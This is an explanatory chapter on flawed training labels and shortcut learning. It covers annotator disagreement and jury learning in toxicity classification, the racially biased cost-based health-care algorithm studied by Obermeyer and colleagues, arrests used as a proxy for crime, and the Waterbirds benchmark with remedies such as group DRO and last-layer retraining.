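Soft labels have drawbacks. With only five votes, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.22, so it only roughly estimates what a larger group would say. The share also includes careless votes and reflects any imbalance in the pool of annotators. A moderator still has to keep the comment or remove it. Gordon and colleagues add that a moderator often needs to know who objects, not just how many. If 40% of readers find a comment harmful and most of them are the people it is about, a site may want to remove it.

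### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues propose jury learning, a method that predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. It combines a language model, which represents the comment, with the kind of recommender system that predicts how much a particular viewer will like a film. The site's moderators describe a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races and politics. The program picks annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 different juries and takes the median verdict.

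On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions were off by an average of 0.90 from individual annotators' ratings. A version of the jury model that identified annotators only by their demographic groups was off by 0.81, and the full version, which also identified them individually, by 0.61. The full version's error also varied less between groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full jury model.

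Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The moderators chose far more varied juries than the dataset's pool of annotators, which was 74% white. Their juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original annotators more than usual.

This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because there is no independent answer to compare them with. The researchers could still check how well the model represented the chosen jurors. Its error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

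Somebody has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues leave this to whoever deploys the classifier. They accept that a person who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend publishing each jury's composition so that users can challenge it. They also worry that a platform could blame its own decisions on the jury. The jurors never deliberate or even see the comment, so the system may attribute a view to someone who would reject it.

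A majority vote also has a jury, made up of the annotators the dataset's builders recruited. The builders usually didn't think of recruitment as choosing a jury, and users normally can't find out who was on it.

### How little demographics predict

Describing jurors by race, gender or politics makes sense only if those categories help predict how a person will rate a comment. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets with about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people. The datasets cover offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the annotator.

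For annotators who also appeared in the training data, demographics helped a little and the ID helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no real difference. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics helped with familiar annotators mainly when a person's combination of characteristics was unique in the test data, so the demographic description worked as an ID. There was no consistent gain for people who shared a common profile.

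The evidence is mixed. In 2023, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found that demographics predicted individual ratings better than IDs did. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the choice of datasets and models may explain the difference. Orlikowski and colleagues' own annotators were all American, and they had no data on politics or beliefs, which mattered a good deal for the anti-Black posts. In the jury experiment, group information accounted for only 0.09 of the 0.29 improvement over the standard classifier.

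Individual annotators' habits seem to be stable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who labelled sentence pairs for natural language inference and explained their choices. A program that guessed which of the four had written a label and explanation was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% from an average of 50. A language model also imitated a person better when it was trained on their past answers than when the prompt described them. If toxicity ratings work the same way, a model needs a history of someone's ratings to represent that person, but most toxicity datasets have only a few ratings per person.

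### Language models as raters

Replacing the annotators with a language model would be much cheaper, but whether this preserves their disagreements depends on what one measures. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with people who applied the same labelling rules to political texts, and found that models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other. Where people disagreed more with each other, models also disagreed more with people. The paper concludes that the text or the rule may be ambiguous, and that a mismatch with a human label isn't necessarily the model's mistake.

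That is reassuring about accuracy, but a model can pass this test without reproducing any disagreement. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, two random people agree about it 52% of the time. A model that always answers "toxic" agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but its answers don't show that the other 40% disagree.

Ni and colleagues asked models to predict what share of annotators would choose a label. Their data included posts from the social network Gab that people had rated for hate speech. On posts that closely divided the annotators, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models of the same size, coming closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Prompting the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself was not the problem. In the cases the researchers read, the reasoning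 models mostly answered as if every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way.

Small models trained on repeated human ratings did better than the prompted models on most of the datasets, but the results on hate speech were mixed. On a random sample of posts, the best small model's predicted disagreement correlated at 0.55 with the actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. On closely divided posts, the best prompted model was off by 17 percentage points and the best small model by 25.

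The reasoning models in that study date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Beyond Consensus* still describes methods for simulating annotators as limited and reports mixed results from reasoning. *Beyond Hard Labels*, from November 2026, reports that the spread of models' labels only partly matches the spread of people's. It also notes that the match varies by model, so the choice of model affects the labels somewhat as the choice of annotators does.

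### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users who need to move. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Forum operators who use the discussion software Discourse are already planning to switch to general language models.

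Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Developers also used it to filter language models' training text, and then to grade those models' output. A filter that too often flags African American English as toxic removes much of the dialect from the training text, and a test based on the same scores won't detect the loss.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, it labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. Outsiders can measure the dialect bias but can't trace its cause, because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were. To keep some record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

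The replacements have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of categories, and the company can change the model behind it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download, take a written policy as part of their input, so a site can define toxicity itself. But the result depends on who writes the policy, and few people track changes to its wording.

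## Health-care costs used as the label for medical need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems usually use an algorithm to help decide who gets a place. The algorithm's designers want to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but hospital databases don't record need directly. Designers usually use the cost of each patient's care in the following year as the label instead.

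A proxy label is a recorded quantity that designers use in place of what they want to predict, and it can mislead a model even when every value is correct. Medical bills are a proxy label when they are used to represent medical need. A bill is a matter of record, unlike the toxicity of a comment, which annotators may dispute, but it records what was charged for care rather than how much care the patient needed.

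### Equal scores, unequal health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm used by a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems apply algorithms of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely examine such products, but the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with the hospital's medical records. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015.

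The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were in the top 3% for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, an unbiased score satisfies

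$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Their main measure of H was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year whose costs the algorithm was predicting. They also ran the comparison with cost in place of health:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
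| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

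The researchers simulated a programme without this gap by replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This much-quoted increase is probably larger than any real algorithm would produce, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict, and never brought in sick white patients from below the threshold.

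### Why the same illness costs less

Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack the transport, childcare or time off work they need to get to a clinic, and in this population poorer patients are more likely to be Black. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted noticeably more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues don't establish how much each cause contributes, but any of them will lower the cost of a patient's care without making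 the patient healthier.

### A perfect predictor of cost

Suppose two equally ill groups each have ten patients with six chronic conditions, ten with five, ten with four and ten with three. Care costs $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,400 in group B, which has more trouble getting care.

| Conditions | Patients in each group | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | $12,000 | $8,400 |
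| 5 | 10 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 | 10 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| 3 | 10 | $6,000 | $4,200 |

The programme has 40 places. If it took the sickest patients, it would take everyone with five or six conditions, 20 from each group. A model that predicts every bill to the dollar instead selects 30 patients from group A and 10 from group B. It selects group A patients with four conditions, who cost $8,000, ahead of group B patients with five, who cost $7,000. The selected patients have an average of five conditions in group A and six in group B.

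If care costs c dollars per condition in a group, a cost threshold of t admits patients with at least t/c conditions. A threshold of $8,000 therefore requires four conditions in group A and 5.7 in group B. The model already predicts cost without error, so training on more patients or using a larger network would not help.

### When a better model makes the ranking worse

If the model in this example were given only the number of conditions, it would predict $1,700 per condition, the average across both groups. It would be wrong about every patient's bill but would rank the patients correctly by medical need. Adding last year's bills, which reveal who has trouble getting care, would improve its cost predictions but worsen its choice of patients.

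Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version of this. Let Y be the true outcome, X the features the model already has, and Z an extra feature. A model trained on the proxy predicts Y at least as well without Z whenever

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},\, Y \mid X) \le 0$$

where Ŷ with the subscript X,Z is the prediction that uses both. In words, among patients who look the same on X, the predictions that use Z don't tend to be higher for those with greater need. In the example the covariance is exactly zero, because patients with the same number of conditions are equally ill. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and extra features help.

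Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic copy of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on all 150 available features and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the model with fewer features found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients.

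More data helps when the label is right but the training set has too few examples from one group. A better model can also correct for a flawed proxy if someone knows from another source how the proxy is distorted. For example, an estimated 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a model that builds in this difference, which could not be learned from the diagnoses alone, and predicts diabetes better than ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses.

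### Changing the label

The more direct repair is to predict something else. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, again without race, changing only the label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, using patients held out of training:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
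|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but changed the other columns less. The model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, so a hospital that mainly wanted to prevent expensive emergencies would have lost very little by predicting health instead of cost.

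The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and likewise found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training method, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test probably favoured the new label, since the index included health and the researchers measured the remaining bias in chronic conditions. When the study appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for release.

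Human review had corrected much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked. Doctors were not entirely free to choose, because eligibility also depended on factors such as insurance and where a patient lived.

### Specification gaming or a badly chosen objective?

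The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms to the literal genie who hears "I want to be rich" and replies, "Okay, Rich." The comparison fits under the broad definition of specification gaming, since the algorithm scored well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended.

But the usual examples involve a route to a high score that nobody foresaw, such as a robot arm flipping a block it was supposed to stack. The cost algorithm's designers trained it to predict cost, and it did so by ordinary means. "A badly chosen objective" is a more useful description because it makes clear that the objective needs to change. Testing on new patients can reveal that a classifier has learned the wrong rule, but here it would only have confirmed that the cost predictions were good. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of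 Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds for a similar reason.

Predicting cost was standard practice in the industry. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the manufacturer could reasonably suppose that the most expensive patients had the most to gain. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and that it raises some other costs, such as primary care. So even a designer who cared only about money had a reason to use avoidable costs as the label instead. Choosing between these labels requires deciding what the programme is for, and a training procedure can't make that decision.

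### Arrests as a label for crime

American courts use risk scores that are meant to estimate whether a person will commit another crime, but designers train them on arrests. If two people have the same arrest record and one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again, so the model may wrongly rank them as the higher risk. The direction of the bias is also less predictable than with medical costs. Minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, but Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied 3.5 million violent incidents reported to police in 16 states and found that arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. Arrest rates for robbery and assault were generally higher for white offenders, largely because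 police made fewer arrests in places with a larger share of Black offenders. Courts also have no complete record of offences to compare with arrests, whereas hospitals can compare bills with blood tests. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, note that most tests of these tools for bias nevertheless treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime.

### Auditing a label when every measure is a proxy

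Chronic conditions are a proxy too, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Even blood pressure is on record only for people who turned up. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues accept this, and recommend checking a label against several imperfect measures:

1. Establish which decision the score informs, and what quantity would ideally guide it. This is the ideal target.
2. Find out which variable the model actually predicts. The playbook imagines a hospital team that can say only that its software predicts "risk", until someone finds in the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost.
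3. Sort people by score and, at each level, compare the groups' averages on some other measure of the ideal target.
4. Repeat the comparison with measures that have different faults.

Such an audit can use an imperfect measure, and knowing which way the measure errs often helps. If poor access to care leaves more illness undiagnosed among Black patients, counting diagnoses understates how ill they are, and the true gap at a given score is larger than 26.3%. Laboratory values exist only for patients who had the test, but they don't depend on spending. Because these measures have different faults, they are unlikely to all produce the same false gap.

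The audit can still go wrong if the programme changes what the audit measures. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalysed the hospital data and found that the relationship between cost and illness was different for enrolled patients, perhaps because closer supervision led to more treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues had run checks that they say rule out a large effect of the programme on their health measures. A harder problem is that the sickest patients may not be the ones extra care would help most. Estimating that benefit requires evidence about what happens with and without the programme, which comparing labels cannot provide.

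The same method applies to other hospital tools, for which Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues list similar mismatches:

| Purpose of the tool | Ideal target | What it predicts or measures | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Urgent medical condition | Nurse's rating and expected use of resources | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Clinic scheduling | Choosing to miss an appointment | Any missed appointment | Some patients can't get there |
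| Preventive care | Start of a disease | A billing code for the disease | Coding varies with doctor, hospital and insurance |

For emergency triage, the researchers had doctors and nurses list the conditions they would least want to miss, then checked how often the existing method caught them. It caught them much more often in white patients than in Black patients. The researchers looked mainly at missed cases because an unnecessary quick assessment does little harm, whereas an unnecessary place in a care-management programme keeps someone else out.

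### Follow-up work and regulation

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern in a national survey, so it is not limited to one hospital. Among people in the highest-spending group, Black people had slightly higher health-care costs than white people but were considerably sicker.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, present AEquity, a method meant to detect a biased label before anyone trains a full model on it. AEquity estimates how many examples a small network needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the estimates differ for patients with the same label, the label may mean different things in the two groups. With only 1,024 patients, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by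 a factor of about 1.4 when total cost was the label, but did not differ significantly when chronic conditions were the label. The method needs little data and computation, but it compares the groups with each other and not with any measure of need, so it could miss a label that was equally wrong for both.

*Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers still often use spending or the number of medical visits to measure health.

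In a 1977 discrimination case, *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that used height and weight as proxies for strength when hiring guards, which excluded many women. For medical algorithms, the main federal response is a 2024 rule on discrimination in health programmes. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* warns that many tools used in health care fall outside that definition. A federal court has since struck down parts of the rule, but only as they apply to gender identity, and the US health department says the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026).

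The rule's wording covers biased inputs better than biased labels. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty to identify such tools would apply to the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it used age and sex. If its makers removed those inputs and kept cost as the label, the duty would no longer apply, though the bias could remain.

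## Waterbirds: correct labels with misleading backgrounds

A model can learn the wrong rule from a coincidence in its training examples even when every label is correct and records exactly what the designers want to predict. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to say whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. In 95% of the training photographs, waterbirds appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land.

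### Name That Dataset

Researchers had worried about unrepresentative image collections for years. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros devised a game called Name That Dataset, in which a classifier guesses which collection a photograph came from. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers working from crude summaries of each image could do this, although the collections were all meant to sample the visual world widely and so should have been hard to tell apart. Torralba and Efros also found that a model trained on one collection did badly on the others. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that they attributed most of the bias to the collections' different goals, but concluded that some would remain even in pictures of isolated objects.

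Later dataset builders tried to solve the problem by gathering far more images from more varied sources. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of these newer collections: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. After training on a million images from each, a neural network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% across all twenty ways of choosing three collections from six. Even a tiny network with about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on YFCC, CC and DataComp.

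As a control, Liu and He randomly split a single collection into several pretend collections. The network could only memorise which image belonged to which, and the task soon became intractable as they added images. This suggests that the real collections differ in ways that carry over to new pictures. The features the network learned while telling the real collections apart were also of some use for recognising objects, which suggests that it had learned differences in content and not just in file format.

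A recognisable source becomes a shortcut only when it correlates with the label, for example if most of the cats come from one website and most of the dogs from another. Waterbirds was built with a similar correlation between the background and the type of bird.

### Four groups of birds

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Two types of bird and two types of background make four groups. The accuracies below are for ordinary training, as measured by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*:

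| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

Weighted by the size of the groups, these accuracies average 97.3%, which looks excellent. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the column:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; \text{accuracy on group } g$$

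The model's accuracy on waterbirds on land is 72.6%. These errors barely affect its average accuracy because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images. If the model got every one of them wrong, its average accuracy would fall by less than a percentage point.

A test set with the same mix as the training set would contain too few birds on mismatched backgrounds to measure accuracy on them reliably, so Sagawa and colleagues gave half of the test birds of each type a mismatched background. To calculate average accuracy, they weighted the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set.

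### Why the background wins

A rule that labels an image "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is wrong on the other 240, where the bird and background don't match. Most people would prefer a rule based on the bird's shape that is right 90% of the time on any background, since its worst-group accuracy is 90% instead of zero. But training minimises average loss, which is lower for the background rule. Its cross-entropy loss is about 0.20 if it assigns a probability of 0.95 to its labels, while the shape rule's is about 0.33 at a probability of 0.90.

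A model that uses both cues can still misclassify birds on mismatched backgrounds. For simplicity, this example assumes that the two types of bird are equally common and that the cues' errors are independent. The best way to combine the cues is then to add their log-odds. The background contributes log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the shape contributes log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. When they disagree, the background outweighs the shape by 0.74, so the model gives the label that matches the background a probability of 0.68. It therefore classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird even when the shape cue is correct.

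If the shape cue is instead 97% accurate, it contributes 3.48 and outweighs the background. Real networks fall between these two cases, depending on how long they train. After one pass through the training images, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The average above 95% shows that the network was by then using the bird as well. It also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had partly memorised these rare images instead of learning a rule that would work for new ones.

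### Simple features and textures

The arithmetic above assumes that the background is the more accurate cue, but networks can also rely on a cue because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which several features each predicted the label. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The networks relied only on the simplest feature. When the researchers scrambled it, the networks' AUC (the chance of scoring a random positive example above a random negative one) fell to 0.5, no better than guessing. When they scrambled all the complex features instead, the AUC stayed at 1.0.

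This was an extreme case with made-up features, and much of the other early evidence also came from partly artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often credit the bias for networks' success on new data, since a simple rule that fits is usually more likely to hold there than a complicated one. The bias does harm when the simple rule is the wrong one. In Waterbirds, a network can identify the background from colour and texture across most of the picture, but it needs finer detail to tell a gull from a landbird.

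Networks can also favour an object's texture over its shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, which standard networks classify as an elephant. When texture and shape suggest different categories, people usually go by shape. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does so for only 21.4% of such pictures. The figure rises to 81.4% if the network trains instead on copies of ImageNet's pictures with the original textures removed. The same type of network can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage this. The network trained on altered pictures is also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, classifying 60.3% correctly, compared with 76.0% for the network trained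 on the originals.

Geirhos and colleagues treat such cases as examples of shortcut learning, which requires both a misleading cue in the dataset and a model that learns to use it. Many misleading cues come from nature rather than careless data collection. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network described an empty green hillside as a "herd of grazing sheep".

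Geirhos and colleagues attribute the model's part of the problem to its training task, which is to tell classes apart and can be done with any feature that separates the categories in the dataset. They also doubt that scale alone will help, because very large datasets still contain systematic links of this kind.

### Training for the worst group

If minimising the average loss is the problem, one remedy is to minimise something else. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

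$$\min_{f}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

where n_g is the number of training images in group g. To do this in practice, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group, and the weights add up to one. Whenever the model has a high loss on an image, the procedure increases the weight of that image's group and rescales the others. It then updates the model's parameters in proportion to the group's weight, so the groups with the highest losses get the most attention.

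On its own, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 60.0% to 76.9%. A large network can fit every training image, and once the losses in all groups are near zero, group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters to stop the network from memorising the training images. An ordinary model with this penalty can't fit everything, and it fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, so its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%.

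The smallest group still lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test images, while the largest lost only 1.0. To offset this gap, the researchers add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a number they tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the model has to fit the rare birds more closely before training shifts to the other groups. After tuning, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% and average accuracy was 93.5%.

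Showing the model each group equally often did nearly as well on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%. It didn't help on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which "no" and "never" suggest a contradiction. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Group size is only a rough guide to which examples have high loss, whereas group DRO adjusts to the losses directly.

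### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs to know the background of every training image. Somebody knows this for Waterbirds, because somebody pasted the birds, but for most datasets people would have to label it by hand. Liu and colleagues look for the mismatched images automatically, on the assumption that a briefly trained model will get them wrong:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes, so that it can't memorise everything.
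2. Collect the training images it misclassifies. Call this the error set, E.
3. Train a new model from scratch, counting each image in E several times.

If λ is the number of times each of these images counts, the second model minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} L(y_i, f(x_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

The error set for Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Based on the published proportions, it had about 257 images in total, including roughly 70 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and only four landbirds on land. If λ were 50, for example, the background would match the bird in about two thirds of the reweighted data, compared with 95% before reweighting.

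More than half of the error set therefore consists of birds on matching backgrounds. They seem to be there because waterbirds are scarce, at 23% of the training images. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping each image in the set for another from the same group made almost no difference, so the method works by rebalancing the groups, not by finding especially informative photographs.

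An ordinary model in the same experiments had a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, so Just Train Twice closes much of the gap to group DRO without using group labels for training. But it still needs group labels for validation, to choose λ and decide when to stop training the first model. When Liu and colleagues made these choices by average accuracy, as a team without group labels would have to, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. The method did as well with 119 group-labelled validation images as with the full set, but with half that number its worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

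### The network had learned the bird

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both retrain the whole network, as if it had failed to learn what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that assumption by putting the test birds on a plain grey background. They did this for networks trained with different strengths of link between bird and background:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
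|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

When the images had no background, the network trained on the usual data recognised birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds did almost as well. All these networks had first been trained on ImageNet, which includes many animal species, so some of their ability to recognise birds probably came from there. However, results were similar on other image sets with networks trained from scratch.

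The explanation lies in the network's last layer. Everything before it turns the photograph into a list of features, φ(x), and the last layer adds these up with a weight for each:

$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$$

A simplified network might have one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If their weights are 2 and 3, a waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the network classifies it as a landbird, although the bird feature is correct. On Waterbirds, a real network's score is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so changing only the weights can repair the error.

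Kirichenko and colleagues discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in this set, so the new layer gives it less weight. This amounts to logistic regression, the method used for the spam filter earlier, and takes minutes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The network shouldn't have already trained on these images, because it may have memorised their labels.

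| Method | Group labels it needs | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97–98% | 60–75% |
| Group DRO | training and validation images | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Just Train Twice | validation images | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation images | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The range in the first row is wide because three research teams tuned and stopped ordinary training differently, so gaps of a point or two between the remedies mean little. All of the remedies lower average accuracy by about four points. Some loss is unavoidable, because the background is informative when 95% of birds match it. If a model will only be used on photographs with that mix, ordinary training is the better choice. Worst-group accuracy matters more when the mix may change, or when errors on a rare group do serious harm.

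Last-layer retraining also has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. When the much simpler digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network did not learn enough about vehicles for retraining the last layer to work. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that key attributes a network has computed sometimes disappear towards the last layer. Retraining on features selected from all layers raised worst-group accuracy significantly on several standard tests.

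### When nobody has labelled the groups

Waterbirds is a convenient test because its designers know the misleading cue and can make any number of mismatched images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried to imitate less convenient conditions. They compared group DRO, last-layer retraining and three newer methods on five other image datasets, but did not test Just Train Twice. For most of the datasets, they allowed only 800 training and 200 validation images, with a misleading cue that matched the label 98% of the time. This left the smallest groups with eight training images and two validation images each.

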